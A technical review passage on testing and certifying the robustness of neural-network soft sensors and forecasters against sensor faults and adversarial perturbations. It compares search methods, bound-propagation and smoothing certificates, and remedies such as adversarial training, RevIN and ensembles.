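*Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a true soft sensor, which estimates a quality measure of growing silicon crystals from eight readings, such as heater power and rotation speed. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a soft sensor that estimates how far heat deforms a rotor, here with small perturbations only. For three search methods that both papers used, the table gives the mean absolute error on perturbed inputs divided by the error on normal inputs.

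| Search method | Silicon crystal (2024) | Rotor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the output directly | 9.5 | 1.08 |
| Guided by a physical model of the process | 3.4 | 1.22 |
| Guided by a physical model, with memory of earlier steps | 2.6 | 1.36 |

The methods rank in the opposite order on the two soft sensors. An engineer who used only the third method would have concluded that faults could make the crystal estimate 2.6 times as inaccurate, but another method made it 9.5 times as inaccurate. The methods may not explain the whole difference, because the 2024 paper states the budget only for the third, which could change each input by at most 5 percent of its range.

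The method that pushes the output directly comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (2022). In 2024, Guo and colleagues dismissed it as impractical because its false estimates are so far off. They were studying deliberate manipulation and using the perturbations for adversarial training. For measuring robustness, though, the largest error found within a given perturbation budget is the most informative result, even if it is conspicuous.

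They also searched on a substitute network and applied the perturbations to the real one, which probably understates the harm. In Mode and Hoque's tests, perturbations found in repeated steps on one network raised that network's error by 22 to 26 percent, but raised other networks' errors by only 11 to 19 percent. An engineer who has the deployed model should search on that model.

Hu and colleagues tested a network that predicts a fuel cell's remaining life by forecasting its voltage decline. Their data came from a 1,020-hour ageing test. The program creates many altered copies of a window, keeps each reading within its perturbation budget and its channel's permitted range, and favors copies that raise the error while staying close to the original. In the case they show, perturbations within a budget of 0.03 in normalized units raised the root mean squared error from 0.0012 to 0.0125 and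 lowered R² from 0.995 to 0.484.

Hu and colleagues measure this tenfold increase from starting windows that are common in the data but where the error has a steep slope, so the search begins where the model is most sensitive. This saves computing time, but the increase describes the model's weak points and is not an average over ordinary windows. The physical limits are also hard to check. The paper's table of limits gives the total voltage a mean of 27.3, but the text puts the initial voltage at 3.325 V, so some limits appear next to the wrong channels.

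Other searches train a program to choose the perturbations. *A novel adversarial attack method for time series regression* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to maximize the perturbations' cumulative effect on models of simulated jet engines. A cumulative measure suits slow processes, where a small error that lasts for hours can matter more than one bad estimate.

### A failed search proves nothing

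The largest error a search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case error. If the search finds no harmful perturbation, the model may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

Suppose a plant's software rounds temperatures to the nearest degree before they reach the battery model. Tiny changes in temperature then have no effect on the output, so the slope for temperature is zero and a gradient search does not change that input. But moving the temperature from 25.4 to 25.6 °C changes the rounded value by a whole degree and the estimate by 0.8 points. The output of decision-tree models also stays constant over small input changes, so these models need a search that does not use gradients.

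In the traffic forecasts of Liu and colleagues, the program failed to find the most harmful perturbation when it altered only one or three series. The loss was 0.228 on clean data, 0.219 with one series altered, 0.215 with three and 0.464 with nine. The program was allowed to leave the data unchanged, so the true worst-case loss cannot be below 0.228. One likely reason for the failure is that the program steers the forecast towards a chosen false value instead of maximizing the loss. Another is that the series it alters most in the unrestricted search need not be the most harmful ones to alter alone.

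Hu and colleagues argue that their search approaches the worst case as the number of generations grows without limit. Their timing comparison used 100 generations of 300 candidates, and the argument does not establish how close a search of that size comes to the worst case.

Engineers can catch some search failures with simple checks. The error found should never fall when the budget grows or when the program may alter more channels, because the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. It should also be at least as large as the error from any stress-test fault that fits within the same budgets. Passing these checks makes a search more credible but doesn't prove that it found the worst case.

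### Do worst cases matter for sensors?

The main objection to worst-case testing is that it misleads buyers of industrial models, because such perturbations almost never arise by chance. How likely they are depends on how many independent errors have to push the prediction in the same direction. If a linear model gives all 840 values in a battery window equal weight, and each has an independent random error of up to ε in either direction, the worst-case prediction error is about 50 standard deviations from zero, so noise will never come close. With only two readings, about 4 percent of random draws reach at least 80 percent of the worst case.

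Calibration errors are more like the second case than the first. If each of seven channels has a constant offset, only 128 combinations of high and low readings are possible, and one of them gives a linear model its largest overestimate for offsets of those sizes. If the signs are random, about 8 of every 1,000 installations will have that combination, and they will have it in every window until someone recalibrates the sensors. The objection is therefore sound for searches that alter hundreds of readings independently, as most published searches do, but weak for searches over a few persistent faults.

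A worst-case figure misleads a buyer who mistakes it for the expected error. Hu and colleagues present their perturbations as imitations of real operating disturbances but do not compare them with recorded ones. They acknowledge that the realism of their examples depends on how well the assumed data distribution and physical limits match those of the plant. A buyer who wants to know how often a model will fail needs to know how often faults occur, which a search for the worst case does not measure.

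The worst case limits the harm from every disturbance in the set, including the correlated ones that defenders of worst-case testing say random sampling misses. However, a search generally gives only a lower limit on the worst-case harm. A formula gives the exact value for a linear model, but establishing an upper limit for a neural network requires a proof. Even a proven limit covers only the chosen set, so a result for thermometer errors of up to 0.5 °C does not apply to a probe that has drifted by 5 °C.

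The point about correlated disturbances is stronger, but random noise is too easy a comparison because ordinary stress tests already include constant offsets. A search is most useful for finding combinations that nobody thought to list. In the two-reading battery model, if both instruments read too high, by 0.005 V and 0.5 °C, the estimate moves by only 0.15 points because the two effects partly cancel. If the voltmeter reads too low instead, the estimate moves by 0.65 points. The main benchmarks add only positive offsets by default, so they would miss this combination, but a single gradient-sign step finds it.

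## Proven bounds on the prediction error

A *certified bound* is a proven limit on the prediction or its error over a whole perturbation set. A search cannot provide this guarantee because it may miss the most harmful perturbation. Verification programs cannot test every window in the set, since there are usually infinitely many, so they replace each reading with a range and calculate how every layer of the network changes it.

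### Pushing a range of inputs through a network

An invented network estimates a battery's charge from one standardized voltage v and one standardized temperature u. Its two hidden neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(v + u), h₂ = ReLU(v − u), charge = 60 + 10h₁ − 20h₂.

For v = 0.2 and u = 0.1, the estimate is 60 + 3 − 2 = 61 percent. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, v lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and u between 0 and 0.2. *Interval bound propagation* tracks the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity.

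| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| v + u | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| v − u | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Charge (%) | 60 + 1 − 6 = 55 | 60 + 5 − 0 = 65 |

The network's true range is only 57 to 64. Intervals overestimate it because they are computed for each neuron separately, although both neurons receive the same voltage and temperature. An estimate of 65 would need both h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0, which is impossible because the first requires v = 0.3 and u = 0.2, while the second requires v to be no larger than u.

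*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of this connection. The sum v + u is never negative here, so h₁ equals v + u. The program encloses h₂ between two straight lines:

0.5(v − u) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.75(v − u) + 0.075.

Substituting these into the formula for the charge gives

58.5 − 5v + 25u ≤ charge ≤ 60 + 20u.

Over the allowed readings, the left side is at least 57 and the right side at most 64, so the bounds happen to be exact. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up. A lower line with a slope of 0 or 1 instead of 0.5 would have given a looser upper limit of 65. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), uses gradient ascent to improve its bounds.

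Pal and colleagues use *star sets*, which describe a set of inputs by a center, several directions and limits on how far the inputs can move in each direction. In the example, the center is (0.2, 0.1), and the directions are (0.1, 0) for voltage errors and (0, 0.1) for temperature errors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The first layer's sums change the center to (0.3, 0.1) and the directions to (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The first direction still represents a voltage error, which moves both sums together. Weighted sums and convolutions transform the set exactly, so only functions such as ReLU require an approximation.

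### Sound, incomplete and exact methods

All three methods are *sound*, meaning that the range each one computes contains every output the network can return for the allowed inputs. A method is *incomplete* if its range may also contain outputs that no allowed input produces. For example, suppose the true charge is 60 percent and the estimate must stay within 4.5 points of it (55.5 to 64.5). The network satisfies this requirement, but the interval method can't prove it.

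Exact methods remove the overestimate by splitting the problem into cases. If v is at least u, the invented network reduces to 60 − 10v + 30u, which ranges from 57 to 64. If v is smaller, it reduces to 60 + 10v + 10u, which ranges from 62 to 64. *Branch and bound* makes such splits only where the current bounds are too loose to be conclusive. *Mixed-integer linear programming* represents each neuron's two cases with a variable that is 0 or 1 and uses a general-purpose solver for the search.

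The number of cases can double with every neuron whose input might be positive or negative, so 32 such neurons can produce up to 4.3 billion cases. In practice, small perturbations leave many neurons' inputs on one side of zero, and solvers can discard large groups of cases at once, but the doubling is the main reason exact methods scale poorly to large networks.

Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that an output very close to a limit may fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network. Rounding hardly matters when the tolerance is several percentage points, but a bound that meets its limit by only a millionth of a point is unreliable.

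### One fuel-injection sensor measured five ways

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network as a soft sensor to estimate how much fuel an engine had injected. Its input is a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another. The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons, because it has to be small enough for an engine controller.

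Wong and colleagues scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1. They allowed an error of up to 1 percent in each reading of the first sensor and 0.1 percent in the reading of the second, based on the noise in real measurements. They measured the mean relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true quantity, averaged over 1,000 test examples. The random-noise column shows the average over 1,000 draws from the allowed errors, and the search column shows the result of a ten-step gradient search.

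| Training | Clean | Random noise | Search | Exact worst case | Looser proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% | 50.1% |
| With random noise added | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Robust for large quantities only | 6.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 38.8% |

Random noise raised the standard network's error by about 2 points, but the worst case raised it by 39. Testing only random noise would have missed nearly all of this weakness. The search came within 2 points of the exact result, which is reassuring for searches on small networks, though only the exact solver could show how close it came. The solver took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 examples, or about a second each.

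The averages combine very different results for small and large injections. In the standard network, the exact worst-case error averaged 125 percent for quantities below 0.2 and 15 percent for quantities above 0.8. This gap comes mostly from dividing the error by the true quantity. If the typical quantities in those groups are 0.1 and 0.9, the absolute errors are nearly equal, at about 0.13 and 0.14.

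Robust training minimizes a proven upper limit on the squared error. If the network's output can range from ℓ to u and the true answer is y, the squared error is at most the larger of (ℓ − y)² and (u − y)². For the invented battery network, with a range of 57 to 64 and a true charge of 60, this limit is 16, while the squared error on the clean input is 1. Wong and colleagues calculated ℓ and u with the looser proof, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. After this training, the looser proof was also nearly exact.

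Robust training raises the clean error from 6.6 percent to 10.8 percent, and the standard network is also more accurate under random noise. If some injections had the worst allowed error and the rest had random noise, the two networks would have equal average errors when the worst-case share was 2.1/(2.1 + 29.1), or about 7 percent. Independent noise should almost never come close to the worst case, so robust training is hard to justify as protection against it. Robust training makes more sense if the sensors can have persistent errors in a harmful direction, but Wong and colleagues didn't test constant offsets separately.

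A compromise is to apply the robust objective only where accuracy matters most. Wong and colleagues weighted the ordinary squared error on all training data by 0.8 and the robust error on quantities from 0.6 to 1 by 0.2. Within that range, the proven worst-case error fell from 17.8 to 10.7 percent, while the clean error rose from 2.7 to 3 percent. For quantities below 0.2, the proven worst-case error remained above 100 percent.

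The 16.5 percent bound applies to the average error over the 1,000 test examples, for readings that stay within the stated errors. It does not cover a sensor that is wrong by 2 percent, and individual estimates can be further off than the average. The abstract's claim that the bound holds "under any sensor noise" is therefore too broad.

### Battery charge and jet engines

Pal and colleagues verified networks that accept 30 time steps of readings. For the battery, a proof took 0.7 seconds per window when one channel was noisy at the last step and 21 seconds when it was noisy at all 30 steps. With all five channels noisy throughout, the time rose from 36 seconds at a noise level of 1 percent to 92 seconds at 5 percent.

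For this battery network, noise at every step gave the same results as noise at the last step alone. At 2.5 percent noise on all channels, an average of 73.87 percent of the computed output range lay inside the tolerance band in both cases. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last reading affects the output most, but agreement to two decimal places suggests that the network barely uses the earlier readings. This may do little harm to its accuracy, because the inputs include average voltage and current, which already summarize the past.

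The overlap score confirms that the jet-engine network failed on 87 of 100 windows because it was inaccurate. With noise on one sensor at the last step, the score was 13 percent, the same as the share of windows that passed, so in the other 87 no part of the computed range lay inside the tolerance band. Because the range always includes the prediction from clean readings, all 87 clean predictions were already outside the band.

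With noise at all 30 steps, all 13 windows with an acceptable clean prediction could be certified at the lowest noise level, but only 12 at the next and 8 at the highest.

The paper's noise levels are inconsistent. The text gives 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent of the mean, but the results table lists 1, 2.5 and 5 percent. A plot in the appendix also uses the larger values, so these are more likely to be right. The difference matters when comparing these results with a sensor's data sheet. A percentage of the mean is also an awkward unit because it doesn't account for how much the signal varies. If a temperature averages 600 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, 1 percent of the mean is 12 standard deviations.

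Pal and colleagues left out the case where noise affects all 17 engine channels at every time step because it required too much computation. They also consider such widespread noise unlikely in industry. That is plausible when sensors fail independently, but less so for calibration errors, which can affect many sensors slightly and last for months.

They also checked that the predicted life declines as the engine wears, by fitting a straight line through successive output bounds. A falling line does not prove that every prediction is lower than the one before. For example, the sequence 50, 48, 49, 45 has a falling trend but rises from 48 to 49.

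### Aircraft bearings

In EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and an aircraft-equipment maker applied formal verification to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how they verified two requirements for this kind of network:

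- *Stability* means that small changes to the input cause only limited changes in the estimate.
- *Monotonicity* means that signs of growing damage must not make the estimated life longer.

Aviation uses the words "stability" and "robustness" differently from most research on neural networks. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) uses "stability" for disturbances around the training data and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operating domain. A supplier's claim of robustness may therefore not cover small sensor errors.

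Monotonicity can greatly reduce the computation needed for worst-case testing. Suppose that raising any reading of a damage indicator never raises the estimated life, and that each reading can be wrong by up to ε. The lowest estimate then occurs when every reading is ε too high, and the highest when every reading is ε too low. Two predictions therefore give the exact range, provided monotonicity holds for all readings in between.

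Proving a requirement for every possible input was impractical, so Kirov and colleagues checked it around the points of their test set. They combined an incomplete proof method with simulations that look for violations. A case remains undecided if the method finds no proof and the simulations find no violation. The researchers left it to future work to establish how well the test points represent the full range of inputs.

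Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the bearing network and its requirements as a public test problem in *Benchmark*. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the stability tests change 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent. These problems are no longer difficult for verification software. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that five programs took about 2 to 37 seconds to prove a property.

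EASA and Collins Aerospace conclude that the tools need further development before they can handle high-dimensional models. Cofer, who works at Collins, thought that complex networks could not yet meet the requirements for safety-critical aircraft functions, and expected only networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs to do so. The public tests change 16 inputs at once, far fewer than the 840 values in a battery window.

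### Averaging predictions over noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. It adds normally distributed noise to every reading in a window, runs the model on many of these noisy copies and averages the predictions. The average changes only gradually when the window changes, whatever the model's architecture or weights.

To derive a bound, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and let a perturbation move the window X by δ, with an L2 size of d. The noisy copies have a density p centered on X before the perturbation and a density q centered on X + δ after it. The averaged prediction changes by

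∫ f(z)(q(z) − p(z)) dz.

Suppose the model's outputs lie in a range of width R. The change is largest if f returns its highest value wherever q is larger than p, and its lowest value everywhere else. The density q is larger at all points closer to X + δ than to X, so the boundary lies halfway between the two centers, at a distance of d/2 from each. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, a share Φ(d/2σ) of the perturbed copies falls on the high side, compared with 1 − Φ(d/2σ) of the original copies. The averaged prediction can therefore move by at most

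R(2Φ(d/2σ) − 1).

A battery charge between 0 and 100 percent gives R = 100. If the smoothing noise is σ = 0.1 and each of 100 readings is offset by 0.01 standard deviations, the L2 size of the offset is d = √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. Then d/(2σ) is 0.5, Φ(0.5) is 0.691 and the bound is 38 points, which is useless for a tolerance of ±5 points. Reducing the bound to 5 points would require smoothing noise of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would probably hide much of the information in the readings.

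The bound is loose because it holds for every model with outputs in that range, including one that jumps from 0 to 100 halfway between the two centers. A longer window loosens it further, because a constant offset b on n readings has an L2 norm of b√n. With 840 readings, the same offset of 0.01 gives a bound of 85 points.

### Tighter certificates for regression

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, obtain smaller bounds by also measuring how the model responds to the smoothing noise. If C is the variance of the model's outputs on the noisy copies, the averaged prediction can move by at most

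√(C(e^(d²/σ²) − 1)).

They tighten this further with G, the length of the averaged model's gradient:

√(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(d²/σ²) − 1 − d²/σ²) + dG.

If a model predicts a charge of 65 plus 10 times the average of 100 standardized voltage readings, adding 0.01 to every reading changes its prediction by 0.1 points. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of its outputs is 0.1 and G is 1.

| Information about the model | Bound on the change (points) |
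|---|---|
| Output range of 0 to 100 | 38 |
| Variance | 0.13 |
| Variance and gradient | 0.10 |

The last bound is exact because the model is linear, which makes C equal to σ²G². The advantage will be smaller for a neural network with a strongly curved response.

Zhang and Frank tested their method on images, using one network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits and another that estimates people's ages. For rotation, they certified that the estimate would move by no more than 10 degrees. The average L2 size of the certified perturbations was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for an earlier smoothing method. This version also used the known range of possible outputs.

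In a further test, a gradient search first found a violation at about 3.4 times the certified distance, on average. For 2 of 100 images, it found one inside the certified distance, which Zhang and Frank attribute to errors in estimating C and G from a limited number of noisy copies. Their confidence intervals are valid only as the number of copies grows without limit, so these certificates are weaker than the proofs for the fuel-injection network. The user must also deploy the averaged model, which needs thousands of runs for each prediction. That is feasible for a fermenter with new readings every 12 minutes, but probably not for an engine controller.

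The certified distances are also small compared with real sensor faults. The largest offset in SensorFault-Bench, 0.75 standard deviations, has an L2 size of 7.3 when it affects one channel for 96 readings. That is 35 times the average distance certified for the rotation task.

### A guarantee under time warping

An L2 guarantee is poorly suited to late readings, because a short delay can produce a large L2 distance. Liu and colleagues convert an L2 guarantee into one for dynamic time warping. They smooth the model by taking the median of its outputs on noisy copies of the input, which is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. If the input changes by an L2 distance of at most r, the median stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the original input.

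The conversion uses an envelope around the signal, formed by the highest and lowest readings within a few steps of each position. At each step, the program takes the larger of the distances from the reading to the top and bottom of the envelope. Let E be the L2 size of these distances and M the largest of them. The guarantee then covers all signals within a warping distance of

√(M² + r² − E²) − M, if r is larger than E, and 0 otherwise.

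For a constant signal, E and M are zero, so the warping guarantee is as large as the L2 guarantee. For the tank temperatures 20, 20, 30, 22, 21 and 20 °C, with an envelope that reaches one step in each direction, the distances are 0, 10, 10, 8, 1 and 1. E is then 16.3 °C, which is 2.0 standardized units if the channel's standard deviation is 8 °C. With σ = 0.5, as in most of the experiments, the L2 guarantee would have to extend past the 99.99th percentile of the noisy outputs, and the 1,000 copies that Liu and colleagues use are too few to estimate that percentile. The warping guarantee therefore disappears for signals with sharp peaks, which a delay distorts most.

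Liu and colleagues applied the method only to anomaly detectors. The share of windows with any guarantee ranged from 11 percent to 99.9 percent, depending on the data and the detector. The highest share was for a credit-card fraud detector whose F1 score, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, was only 0.003 after smoothing. A detector that hardly ever changes its output is easy to certify. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position* about a classifier that always returns the same class.

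The percentile bounds used for anomaly scores would also work for a soft sensor, because they apply to any numerical output. They would bound how far the smoothed estimate can move, but not its error. This would be most useful where the correct answer doesn't depend on exact timing.

### Faults that the proofs leave out

None of these studies proves a bound for a soft sensor with a frozen channel, a gap or a delay. Wong et al. and Pal et al. set a separate limit on how much each reading can change. To cover a thermometer frozen 10 °C below the true temperature, that limit would have to be at least 10 °C, and a proof covering all changes up to that size would probably fail.

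Some of these faults don't require a proof, because they have a limited number of settings. In a window with seven channels and 96 steps, one channel can freeze after any of the first 95 readings and stay frozen, which gives 665 possible windows. Running the model on all of them gives the exact worst case for that recording. An engineer could also allow a small range of noise around each window and verify the 665 resulting sets. At one second per proof, as for the fuel-injection network, this would take about 11 minutes. The same approach works for gaps and delays of whole steps, but combinations of faults in several channels soon become too numerous to check.

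The existing proofs cover small constant offsets but overestimate their effect, because they also allow each reading to have its own error. The heating-rate model, for example, is sensitive to independent errors but unaffected by a constant offset. A proof restricted to constant offsets has to require the same error in every reading. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's older problem format could not express such linear constraints, but that a new version released in 2026 can. The new version also allows several copies of a network in one problem, which makes it possible to compare predictions for a correct and a faulty window without fixing either in advance.

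In live operation, the program has only the received window, which may already contain a fault. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate cannot be used to tell whether the input was corrupted before it arrived. If a thermometer reads 5 °C too high, a proof for changes of up to 0.5 °C around that reading does not protect against this error. If the fault is known to be smaller than the proven limit, however, the proof also covers the correct window, so the prediction from that window lies inside the computed range.

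Most proofs cover only the network and leave out the software that prepares its inputs. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verification program Marabou to measure how much disturbance the networks in a satellite's fault detector can tolerate, but could not verify the preprocessing. Even rounding to whole degrees can turn a thermometer error of 0.2 °C into an error of 1 °C at the network's input, so a proof that covers errors up to 0.5 °C no longer applies.

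Faults that change the process through feedback control, as in the fermenter, are the hardest to cover because they change the true value as well as the network's output. A bound on the prediction error must account for both changes, and bounding the change in the true value requires a model of the plant and its controller.

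## Testing whether a remedy makes a model more robust

An engineer can try to make an existing model more robust, for example by training it on perturbed windows or by averaging several models. Such a remedy can also do harm. For instance, robust training of the fuel-injection sensor lowered its worst-case error but raised its error on unperturbed inputs.

### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison should use the same architecture, data and test faults with and without the remedy. In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues subtract the untreated model's score from the treated model's, so a negative difference is an improvement. They try at most 40 settings for every combination of dataset, architecture and remedy. Without an equal limit, a remedy could appear to work only because its developers tuned the treated model more thoroughly.

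They also repeated the comparison in all three training runs. In the run where PatchTST was unusually fragile on the Beijing air data, with a degradation ratio of 3.46, training it on faults cut the ratio to about 2.4. In another run, the same remedy raised PatchTST's ratio by 0.16.

The degradation ratio can mislead in either direction unless the clean and fault-time errors are reported with it. In Brandt and colleagues' tests of soft sensors, adversarial training cut the ratio of a heart-rate estimator from 1.82 to 1.18. But it raised the clean error from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute, which is more than the untreated model's average error under faults (12.5). On the traffic data in SensorFault-Bench, adversarial training raised the ratio of the forecaster TSMixer from 1.29 to 1.37, even though it lowered the clean error from 0.63 to 0.57 and the fault-time error from 0.81 to 0.78.

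### Training on the test's own faults

A model that handles the faults in its training data well may still fail under others. Brandt and colleagues trained a soft sensor with sensor dropout, which blanks out whole channels at random by setting them to their training mean. When they blanked out one channel in testing, the model's error averaged 24 percent below that of the same network trained without dropout, but under noise its error was 30 percent higher. Someone who tested only with blanked-out channels might have recommended sensor dropout for a plant with noisy sensors.

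SensorFault-Bench therefore keeps a separate set of faults for training: gradual drifts, amplified signals, clipped signals and short bursts of lost readings. None of these counts towards the score, but some resemble faults that do. The software fills lost readings with the last value, as it does in the scored gap test, and a growing drift resembles a constant offset. One remedy also adds random noise to the training windows. Noise is a scored fault, so part of that remedy's benefit may come from the model having already trained on it.

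### Seven remedies

Windmann and colleagues compared the following remedies on five architectures:

- *Adversarial training* searches for the most harmful small change to a training window, then trains the model to give the correct output for the changed window.
- *Randomized training* adds random noise to the training windows, so it needs no search.
- *Randomized smoothing* works as in the proofs above, except that this version discards the most extreme predictions before averaging.
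- *Ensembles* average the forecasts of several trained models. Errors that differ between the models partly cancel.
- *Adaptive robust loss* replaces the squared error during training with a measure that can give large errors less weight. Training also adjusts how much weight they get.
- *RevIN*, short for reversible instance normalization, standardizes each channel with the mean and standard deviation of the current window. It then reverses the calculation on the forecast.
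- *Fault augmentation* injects the training faults into windows and keeps the correct targets.

PatchTST already normalizes each window, so they tested RevIN only on the other four architectures.

### Results for forecasters

The table shows how each remedy changed the degradation ratio under the worst fault. Each cell gives the range over three training runs, after averaging over architectures.

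| Remedy | Beijing air | Wind turbine | Electrical transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Randomized training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Randomized smoothing | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Ensemble | −0.42 to 0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.03 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 |
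| RevIN | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |

On the Beijing and wind turbine data, where models forecast a single target, adversarial training lowered the ratio in 29 of 30 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. In the main run, adversarial training removed about a third of the relative increase in error under the worst fault. Randomized training lowered the ratio in 27 of the 30 comparisons, but it raised the average clean error on the Beijing data by 0.020 to 0.026, while adversarial training raised it by at most 0.004.

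Neither remedy reliably reduced the ratio on the other two datasets, where lost readings did more harm than wrong values. Making a model less sensitive to small input changes cannot restore the information lost in a gap.

Fault augmentation gave the largest reduction in the average ratio on the traffic data in the main run, and lowered the average in the other two runs. But the whole reduction came from PatchTST, whose ratio fell by between 0.09 and 0.24. The average ratio for the other four architectures rose by about 0.01 in each run. PatchTST had the highest ratio of the five without augmentation, so its ratio had the most room to fall.

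Ensembles reduced errors most consistently. They lowered the average clean error in all 12 combinations of dataset and training run, and the fault-time error in 11, though mostly by less than 0.05. In the run where PatchTST was very fragile on the Beijing data, an ensemble lowered its ratio from 3.46 to 1.39. But in another run, an ensemble raised PatchTST's ratio from 1.35 to 1.91, perhaps because it included some fragile models.

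Adaptive robust loss raised the average fault-time error by 0.07 to 0.10 on the wind turbine data and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the traffic data. Its ratio of fault-time error to clean error was slightly better on traffic because its clean error was higher. Robust losses mainly protect training from outliers in the target values, whereas these tests put faults in the inputs of a trained model. Smoothing had little effect on any dataset.

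The results also depend on how engineers choose between trained versions of a model. When Windmann and colleagues chose treated models by their error on faulty instead of clean validation data, the reduction from fault augmentation grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on the traffic data. However, they did not reselect the untreated models this way, so some of the extra benefit may come from the selection alone.

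### How RevIN can spread a fault

RevIN lowered the average clean error by 0.04 to 0.05 on the electrical transformer data and by 0.05 to 0.06 on the traffic data, so an engineer who checked only those results would have adopted it. But it raised the average ratio and the average fault-time error on every dataset in every run.

The likely reason is that a fault changes the statistics RevIN uses to normalize the window. The invented temperature readings from earlier, 20, 22, 26, 30, 28 and 24 °C, have a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 3.4 °C. A 6 °C offset raises the mean to 31 °C but doesn't change the standard deviation, so the normalized readings stay the same. The network therefore makes the same normalized forecast, and RevIN adds back a mean of 31 °C instead of 25 °C. If the model is forecasting this temperature, the forecast is too high by the full 6 °C.

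If the sensor freezes after the third reading, the channel becomes 20, 22, 26, 26, 26, 26, with a mean of 24.3 °C and a standard deviation of 2.4 °C. The first reading is still correct, but its normalized value changes from −1.5 to −1.8. When RevIN converts the forecast back to °C, it also shrinks any fluctuation to about 70 percent of its proper size.

This explanation fits the results, in which RevIN raised the average ratio under offsets and frozen sensors on all four datasets, though Windmann and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism. A lower error on clean data also raises the ratio, but it cannot explain why the error during faults was higher.

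RevIN can still be worth using. On the electrical transformer data, GRU had lower clean and fault-time errors with RevIN in all three runs. RevIN raised fault-time error on this data by 0.010 on average, but lowered it by 0.029 when mild faults had more weight.

RevIN could have a different effect on soft sensors, whose inputs contain no past target values from which to restore the output's level. Brandt and colleagues switched RevIN off when they tested soft sensors, so their results cannot show whether it would help or harm.

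### Pretraining against sensor failures

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, pretrained a network to repair faulty sensor readings as a first step toward estimating a racing car's sideways speed. Its input was one second of data, with 20 readings from each of 11 sensors. During pretraining, they corrupted about a tenth of the values, typically all of a sensor's readings at once, by replacing them with the sensor's mean, adding an offset of up to three standard deviations in either direction, or adding noise. To reconstruct the original values, the network had to learn how the sensors' readings are related. The researchers then froze this network and trained a small second network to estimate the speed from its output.

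The tests of the pretrained network used one faulty channel at a time, on both the training track and a new one. The pretrained network was more accurate under offsets than a network without pretraining, but only slightly more accurate under noise. It also handled a doubled signal better, although pretraining had not included that fault. A version pretrained only on mean replacement performed best when a channel was set to its mean, but it did worse than the network without pretraining under offsets on the new track.

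Brandt and colleagues also used the method in a self-driving Lexus LC 500. The controller relied on the network's estimate of the angle between the direction the car was pointing and the direction it was moving. They corrupted one wheel-speed signal at a time. Without pretraining, the safety driver had to intervene within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. The car stayed stable with the pretrained network, but faults in the forward-speed signal still made it unstable.

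The comparison does not establish how much of the benefit comes from pretraining itself. The other network's training included no injected faults and ran for 50 passes through the data, compared with 650 for the pretrained one. A fairer comparison would also include an ordinary network trained directly on windows with the same three faults.

### Three remedies on nine soft-sensor datasets

In their 2026 benchmark, Brandt and colleagues applied pretraining, adversarial training and sensor dropout to the same attention-based network. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error relative to the untreated network, whose degradation ratio was 1.72.

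| Remedy | Clean error | Error under faults | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +33% | −3% | 1.25 |
| Sensor dropout | +27% | +10% | 1.48 |
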